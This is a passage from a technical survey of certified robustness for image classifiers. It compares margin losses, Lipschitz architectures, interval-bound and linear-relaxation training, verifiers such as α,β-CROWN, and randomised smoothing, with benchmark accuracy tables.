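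In the example, κ is 0.283 for the runner-up and 0.636 for the third class. The runner-up's κ is below ε = 0.424, so EMMA raises its score by 0.4 to 1.0, equal to the true class's score. The third class's κ is above ε, so EMMA caps it at 0.424 and raises that class's score by 0.599, to 0.699. The true class's probability is then 1/(1 + 1 + e^(−0.301)) = 0.365, and the loss is 1.01. If the network had ranked a rival above the true class, κ would have been negative and EMMA would not have changed that rival's score. Training therefore focuses first on making predictions correct, then on making them more robust as the margins grow.

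During backpropagation, EMMA treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant. Otherwise, the runner-up's raised score would be s_y, and its own score would cancel out of the loss. The table shows the gradients for the two rivals in the example. The larger the gradient, the more strongly training lowers that rival's score.

| Loss | Value | Gradient for the runner-up | Gradient for the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
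| Hinge | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with offset, t = 1 | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| GloRo | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| EMMA | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

EMMA's measured benefit is small but grows with the number of classes. At ε = 36/255, replacing an earlier GloRo loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 28.8% to about 30% on Tiny-ImageNet. Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried adding the full ε·K_yᵢ to every rival class's logit from the start of training. Networks trained this way needed weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius to fit the data, and they performed worse overall.

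### Logit annealing

Certificate regularisation also enlarges margins, by subtracting γ·max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy loss. It pushes up the margin of every correctly classified image with strength γ, however large the margin already is. Lai and colleagues object that the term switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified, and that images with large margins can dominate training.

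Their own loss, logit annealing, does the opposite and reduces the weight of images whose margins are already large:

−T·(1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p is the true class's softmax probability, computed after subtracting an offset ξ from that class's score and then dividing all scores by T. The standard settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin M is 1.30 at M = 0, 0.75 at M = 1 and 0.07 at M = 2. Without the annealing factor (1 − p)^β, these values would be 0.94, 0.79 and 0.50.

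Lai and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that limits how far a low-capacity network can reduce its average margin loss. The theorem gives no usable number for CIFAR images because its capacity bound contains the average length of an image, about 30 for pixel values between 0 and 1, while the loss never exceeds 1. Their measurements are better evidence that the network has limited capacity for large margins, since no training image reached a margin above 2, even with stronger certificate regularisation.

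In a small network with BRO layers, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius (apparently among correctly classified images) rose from 0.258 to 0.284. Even with cross-entropy, the figures are well above zero, so an ordinary loss on a sensible scale already gives a 1-Lipschitz network useful certificates.

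The annealing factor itself may contribute little. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 108/255 was 17.2% with β = 1, the weakest setting tested, and 16.4% with β = 5. Cross-entropy gave 14.4% in a similar network, so the offset and temperature probably account for most of the gain. In the medium-sized BRONet, whose training already included EMMA, adding logit annealing raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. On ImageNet, it improved every reported figure and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%.

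### A larger radius in training than in testing

A network that only just reaches the required margin on its training images will often fall short on new ones, so researchers usually train for a larger radius than the one used in the test. Hu, Zou and colleagues started with a target of a tenth of the test radius, raised it steadily to twice the test radius by halfway through training, and kept it there. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* uses a maximum target of 1.5 times the test radius.

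A single network is often tested at several radii, so its training target is a compromise. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 108/255, the largest of their three standard test radii. Lai and colleagues used the same target on CIFAR and 72/255 on ImageNet.

Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. The LipNeXt with two billion parameters correctly classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images when trained for ε = 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, Hu, Leino and colleagues reported 87.0% clean and 69.5% certified accuracy at ε = 0.25, and 68.1% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1. Clean and certified accuracy reported together should therefore come from the same training run.

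### Model size

Networks with a tight Lipschitz bound tend to underfit, and early attempts to fix this by making them larger gained little. When Hu, Zou and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with EMMA, going from 6 to 12 blocks lowered CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 64.0% to 59.2%. With 18 blocks, training did not converge.

The LiResNet architecture made greater depth possible. Each residual block computes x + Conv(x), with the activation after the sum. The block is therefore a single linear map, and training can estimate its norm directly instead of using the loose bound 1 + ‖Conv‖. Increasing the depth from 6 to 30 blocks raised certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.9%, and 36 blocks brought no further gain. Increasing the width from 64 to 512 channels raised certified accuracy from 64.6% to 66.9%.

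Hu, Leino and colleagues found it more effective to add parameters in dense layers before the output. Eight such layers raised a LiResNet's certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%, and sixteen raised it to 73.7%. Orthogonalising the dense layers with the Cholesky method and giving them residual connections brought the eight-layer network to 75.6%. They argue that large dense layers easily overfit in ordinary networks, but that the Lipschitz constraint largely prevents this.

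*LipNeXt* tests scaling over a much wider range. The table gives its results at ε = 1 on 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
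| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of diminishing gains. The benefit of adding depth shrinks, as successive doublings from 8 to 128 layers change certified accuracy by 2.3, 1.5, 0.7 and −0.1 points.

Another set of runs keeps the size at one billion parameters and varies the shape. Certified accuracy is 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128, and the paper concludes that 32 layers are best. The evidence for this is weak because the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in both sets of runs, with 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. This unexplained gap of 2.1 points is larger than any difference between the five shapes. The trend with width is more reliable, since accuracy rises at every step, by 7.1 points in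 total.

Certified accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows. The LipNeXt with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a certified accuracy of 30.0% on 400 classes but 21.1% on all 1,000. Hu, Zou and colleagues had already found that going from 100 ImageNet classes to 1,000 reduced LiResNet's clean and certified accuracy by about 30%, while an ordinarily trained network lost only 10%.

On small datasets, larger networks eventually overfit. Going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. More training images can counter this overfitting.

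### Generated training images

A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, can supply extra training images. In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues trained diffusion models on the same training sets as their classifiers and generated a million images for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised their largest LiResNet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 66.9% to 70.1%.

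Hu, Leino and colleagues improved the method with a better diffusion model and a filter. A separate classifier scored how well each generated image matched its intended class, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. The filter brings in some outside information, because its classifier was pretrained on 940 million other images before they fitted its last layer to each dataset.

The mix of real and generated images had a large effect on certified accuracy at 36/255:

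| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Training on generated images alone worked better than training on real ones alone. Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier to classify on average, so a Lipschitz network can use less of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to a decision boundary. They don't attribute the result to better image quality. Training accuracy did rise faster on generated images, but the researchers did not test their explanation by, for example, removing the hardest real images.

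Brau and colleagues cite *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks rises steadily as they are trained on more generated images.

In 2025, Lai and colleagues raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7% by adding two million generated images to its training data. On CIFAR-10, also with generated data, BRONet reached certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three standard radii. In 2026, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the same radii, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 87.2% for BRONet.

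### The best certified accuracies

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, appears to hold most of the current records for Lipschitz networks. The table compares it with earlier networks on CIFAR-10 without generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
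| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller LipNeXt model is about the same size as BRONet and has almost the same clean accuracy. LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy grows with the radius, from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 3.4 points at 108/255, so it has larger margins on the images it classifies correctly.

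AOL still has the highest certified accuracy of these networks at radius 108/255, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than LipNeXt's. *LipNeXt* mentions only AOL as an exception to its lead, although SLL's 47.1% is also higher than either LipNeXt result. An older figure of 51.3% for SLL is unreliable because Hu, Leino and colleagues found an error in the public code that made the layer exceed its Lipschitz bound. Later comparisons list 47.1%, presumably the corrected value.

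LipNeXt also does not lead in every comparison on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 without generated images, its larger version ties with SLL at 22.2% certified accuracy for radius 108/255. With generated images, the best LipNeXt result at that radius is 28.3%, below the 29.0% that Hu, Leino and colleagues reported for their improved LiResNet. That LiResNet also has higher certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at radius 36/255, with 37.0% against 35.0%, but only LiResNet trained on generated images there.

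On ImageNet, LipNeXt used no generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Test radius ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86M | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
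| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. The lead shrinks to 0.5 points when BRONet uses them, even though LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt falls slightly behind this version of BRONet.

The improvement at ε = 1 is much larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%, and clean accuracy more than doubles. However, the LiResNet in this comparison has only 51 million parameters, and *LipNeXt* lists no BRONet result at this radius, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from LipNeXt's design and how much from its size.

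## Certifying with interval bounds and linear relaxations

Lipschitz certificates in the ℓ2 norm are weak against changes bounded only in the ℓ∞ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest of the three standard ℓ2 test radii. Most ℓ∞ certificates therefore come from relaxation methods, which bound the scores separately for each image instead of relying on a global constant L.

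### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every neuron an interval that is certain to contain its value. At the input, each interval is centred on the pixel's value and has radius ε. If the centres c and radii r enter a linear layer Wx + b, the layer's outputs have

centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Each output reaches its extreme when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum in the same direction, so the radius is exact for a single layer. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval and computes the new centre and radius from the results. The whole calculation takes two matrix products per layer, compared with one for an ordinary prediction.

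Interval bounds are loose for the earlier network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so both neurons get centre 0 and radius 1. ReLU turns each interval [−1, 1] into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output layer adds the two neurons, which gives centre 1 and radius 1, or the interval [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals contain no information about how the two neurons depend on each other.

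*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) works out this loss for networks without activations. If every input has radius ε, the outputs of two layers have a true radius of |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's radius can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. For example, applying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) twice doubles each coordinate, so the true radius is 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε. After ten such layers, IBP's bound is 32 times too wide.

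IBP is exact on two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. With ten inputs and ten outputs, this leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in W₂W₁ free. Mao and colleagues also show that in a randomly initialised network the bounds loosen polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Rotations, which are ideal for ℓ2 certificates, are bad for interval bounds. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives the example of a recurrent network that, at each step, rotates its state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε, but the IBP radius grows by about 20% per step and passes 20,000ε within 50 steps.

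### Linear relaxations

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence that IBP loses. It bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions instead of constants. (DeepPoly, from 2019, is mathematically identical.) A ReLU whose input v stays positive or stays negative throughout the ball is already linear. If v can range from a negative l to a positive u, CROWN uses the upper line

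u(v − l)/(u − l),

which passes through the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is either v or 0. CROWN picks v if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines.

To bound a score, CROWN works backward from the output layer by layer, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. When the bound depends only on the input, CROWN evaluates it at the worst-case input in the ball. For the example on [−1, 1], the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these are added, so the upper bound is 1. Both lower lines are 0, so CROWN finds the exact range, [0, 1].

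CROWN doesn't always give tighter bounds than IBP. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 3] CROWN's lower line is x for the first term and 0 for the second. Its lower bound on |x| is therefore −1, while IBP gives the exact minimum, 0.

CROWN also takes more computation. Each ReLU's lines depend on l and u, so every layer needs its own pass back to the input, and the total grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes l and u from interval bounds and makes only one backward pass, from the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, place its tightness between that of interval bounds and CROWN in practice.

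*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) cites evidence that even the best convex relaxations, the family that includes CROWN, give very loose bounds on the robust error of networks trained without certification in mind.

### Branch and bound

A complete verifier can settle every case, given enough time. Suppose a ReLU network computes |x| + 0.5, and the task is to prove that its output stays positive on [−1, 3]. CROWN's lower bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove this. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases at a ReLU whose state is undecided. The network is exactly x + 0.5 if x ≥ 0, and −x + 0.5 if x ≤ 0. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case it can't yet prove, unless it finds a real counterexample. Thirty undecided neurons allow more than a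 billion combinations, so the verifier needs good bounds to discard most of them early.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines several improvements and runs mostly on graphics cards. Any lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid for an undecided ReLU, and α-CROWN optimises these slopes by gradient ascent. In the example, giving both neurons the same slope makes the x terms cancel and raises the lower bound on |x| to 0 without splitting. β-CROWN includes the constraints from each split (such as x ≥ 0) in the bound calculation, and cutting planes tighten the bounds further.

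*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools. *Clip-and-Verify*, by α,β-CROWN's developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, lists it as the winner from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample within the time limit and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

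The competition's problems show roughly what is practical. Its CIFAR-10 transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and tools get 100 seconds per image at ε = 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, kept the transformers shallow and narrow because they are hard to verify. The competition also includes VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but with only 18 problems and an average of 20 minutes for each.

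Robust training alone doesn't make a network easy to verify. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network that kept 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them.

### Certified training

Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. For each training image, it computes a lower bound, over the perturbation ball, on how far the true class's score exceeds each other class's score, then applies cross-entropy to these bounds. The resulting loss is at least as large as the worst loss in the ball, so reducing it pushes the network towards robustness that the bounds can prove.

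With IBP, the bounds are so wide at first that training needs a gradual start. It typically begins with a few epochs on unaltered images and then raises ε slowly from zero. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method, also mixed the ordinary and certified losses,

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 as ε increased. Shi and colleagues (2021) shortened this schedule with a special initialisation, a regulariser and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation causes no problem for the certificate here, since after training it is just another linear operation that the bounds take into account.

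CROWN-IBP training uses the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds early on and usually moves to plain IBP bounds as ε grows. More recent methods instead mix IBP with adversarial training. SABR runs an attack to find a damaging point, then propagates intervals only for a small box around it, with a radius of τε for some τ below 1. MTL-IBP adds the two losses directly:

α · IBP loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss.

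Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's box covers only part of the ball, and MTL-IBP gives most of the weight to an attack that may not have found the worst perturbation. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the whole ball after training.

Mao and colleagues measured how these methods change a network's tightness, which they defined as the true radius of the outputs divided by the IBP radius. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. IBP training brings networks close to 1, but the sign restrictions that make this possible also limit what the network can represent, which lowers its accuracy. SABR and similar methods raise tightness less and achieve better certified accuracy. Adversarial training barely raises it, so a network can be robust without tight intervals. In their experiments, certified accuracy improved with width but not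 with depth.

### Why loose bounds often train best

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training on tighter bounds gave worse results, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst loss. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations and certified each result at ε = 0.3, using the same relaxation as in training. They measured tightness separately, on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

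| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

DeepZ uses CROWN's upper line and a parallel lower line through the origin. hBox uses intervals for undecided ReLUs and handles everything else exactly. It is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so with a perfect optimiser it could never do worse than IBP. Its lower result must therefore come from the difficulty of optimising the loss.

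Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], where w is a trainable weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1. For w ≤ 0, CROWN's lower line is 0 and its bound is 1. For w > 0, CROWN switches to the line x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1, and the bound becomes w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0 although the network has hardly changed. The gradient on either side does not reflect the drop, so gradient descent can step over it and fail to recover.

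The other property is sensitivity to the weights. DeepZ has no jumps, but its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that depend on the weights, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. When the first layer's weights move along their gradient, DeepZ's bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For three linear layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000. IBP's bounds remain piecewise linear, so the loss has fewer places where training can get stuck.

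Both properties fit the table only roughly. CROWN-IBP has both problems but still does better than DeepZ, which has one. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, CROWN-IBP even slightly outperformed IBP in a dense network, by 41.1% to 40.4%. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove one problem at a time, but the changes often made another property worse, and none of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

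A more controlled experiment gives better evidence about discontinuity. It widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed. At one setting, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The versions with jumps had strictly tighter bounds, and with few jumps certified accuracy reached 78.3%. As the jumps became more frequent, it fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, about what a network gets by always guessing the same digit. Frequent discontinuities can therefore ruin training even when the bounds are tighter. There was no equally direct test of sensitivity.

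Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens poor local minima. Their first method estimates the gradient of this smoothed loss from 256 sampled networks. They certified every trained network with the same complete verifier, so differences in the final verification can't explain the results.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
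|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat IBP in all four cases, which supports the optimisation explanation. However, part of the reversal came from IBP getting three to four points worse. The smoothed runs, unlike the ordinary ones, also started from an adversarially trained network. At the larger ε on each dataset, ordinary IBP training was still the best of the four. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require stronger regularisation, which loose bounds provide.

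They also developed a version that needs less computation, which averages the gradients of two randomly perturbed copies of the network. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%. Even without smoothing, CROWN was well ahead of IBP, which reached 45.4%. The advantage of loose bounds therefore seems to fade when ε is small and the network is deep enough for IBP's errors to build up. Training the standard seven-layer network with CROWN takes too much computation, so the best results on that network still come from IBP-based methods.

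### How much the methods have improved

Most papers on certified training report one configuration per method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared whole trade-off curves instead in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They used the same seven-layer network for all methods and automatically tuned the learning rate, schedule, loss weights and other settings. They searched for configurations where neither accuracy could rise without lowering the other, using three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. They estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN during the search, then checked the best configurations with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

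Their appendix lists selected points from these curves beside earlier results. For each method, the table shows the listed configuration with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Method | Earlier: clean | Earlier: certified | Retuned: clean | Retuned: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
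| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 33.38% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP certify about eight points more than IBP and have much higher clean accuracy. SABR tends to do best when clean accuracy matters most, while MTL-IBP has slightly higher certified accuracy.

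Progress has stalled at 8/255. In the table's retuned column, all the methods are within one percentage point of each other, and IBP, the oldest, has the highest certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues had already reported 34.97% for IBP in 2021. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a percentage point, so the order of the top three methods is weak evidence of which is best.

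The older methods had been poorly tuned. CROWN-IBP gained most from better tuning, with increases of 3.8 points in certified accuracy and 8.7 points in clean accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. They found that it was important to shift gradually from the ordinary to the certified loss, which later researchers had stopped doing, and that the ordinary loss should have more weight than before.

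All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, tuning on a held-out fifth of the training images instead. At 2/255, the new curves were worse for every method, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but the comparison still suggests that published results overstate how well these networks work on new data.

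Verification was also slow, taking 1,585 hours for the selected SABR networks at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours without changing the final CIFAR-10 curves. Much of the time spent on long verification runs therefore adds little to the comparison between methods.

### Adversarial distillation

Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT (2026) replaces the adversarial part of MTL-IBP's loss with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher network of the same architecture. Given an attacked image, the student network learns to match the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original image, while a separate IBP term keeps the student's bounds tight.

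Unlike ordinary labels, the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's scores is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Both are about half a point above the best retuned results in the table, a gap small enough that it could come from random seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT's 28.19% was the highest in Melis and colleagues' own comparison, but Kaulen and colleagues obtained 30.67% just by retuning MTL-IBP.

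Tuning also complicates the comparison with CC-DIST, an earlier method that distils the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT reached 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. CC-DIST's own published figure is 64.60%, so most of that lead may come from settings that suited AD-CERT better.

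Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much accuracy is still lost in exchange for certificates. At ε = 8/255, the teacher correctly classified 73.6% of unaltered images and 42.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.7% and 36.7% for the student. The student's certified accuracy was 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could raise it by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss at this ε therefore comes from training a network that is easy to certify.

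### ℓ∞-distance networks

The Lipschitz approach also has a version for this norm. An ordinary linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ only if the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1, which tends to average signals away. An ℓ∞-distance network avoids this by replacing the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance,

‖x − w‖∞ + b.

If no coordinate of x moves by more than ε, the distance can't change by more than ε. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius is half the margin. However, the largest coordinate receives all the gradient, and Jovanović and colleagues note that these networks are difficult to optimise.

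SortNet generalises the idea by having each neuron sort the absolute differences between x and w and add them with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% against AD-CERT's 35.84%, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. The limit of about 35% at this ε therefore applies to ReLU networks trained with IBP, not to certified networks in general. Relative to the other methods, SortNet does much worse at small perturbations, where its certified accuracy is 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255.

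## Certifying with random noise

Lipschitz constraints and interval bounds both depend on what happens inside the network, so they restrict its layers or size. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and counts how it classifies many noisy copies of an input. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on the original input.

Lécuyer and colleagues used smoothing to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but the radius they proved was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares.

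### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let the noise be Gaussian, independent in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy input. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then g gives the same prediction after any change with an ℓ2 length below

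R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, gives the simpler formula that most implementations use:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

To prove the simpler formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier. They know only that f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An adversary's change δ moves the centre of the noise to x + δ, and they need to find how small A's share could then become. It is smallest if f rejects A exactly where the moved noise is most common relative to the original noise. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the moved density to the original depends only on the position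 along δ and increases in that direction. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other.

For A to have share p at x, this boundary has to be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the centre of the noise towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 could reduce A's share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

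Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier could be linear. If it is linear and has two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### The smoothed score is Lipschitz

Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that if p(x) is the probability of some class at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for every base classifier.

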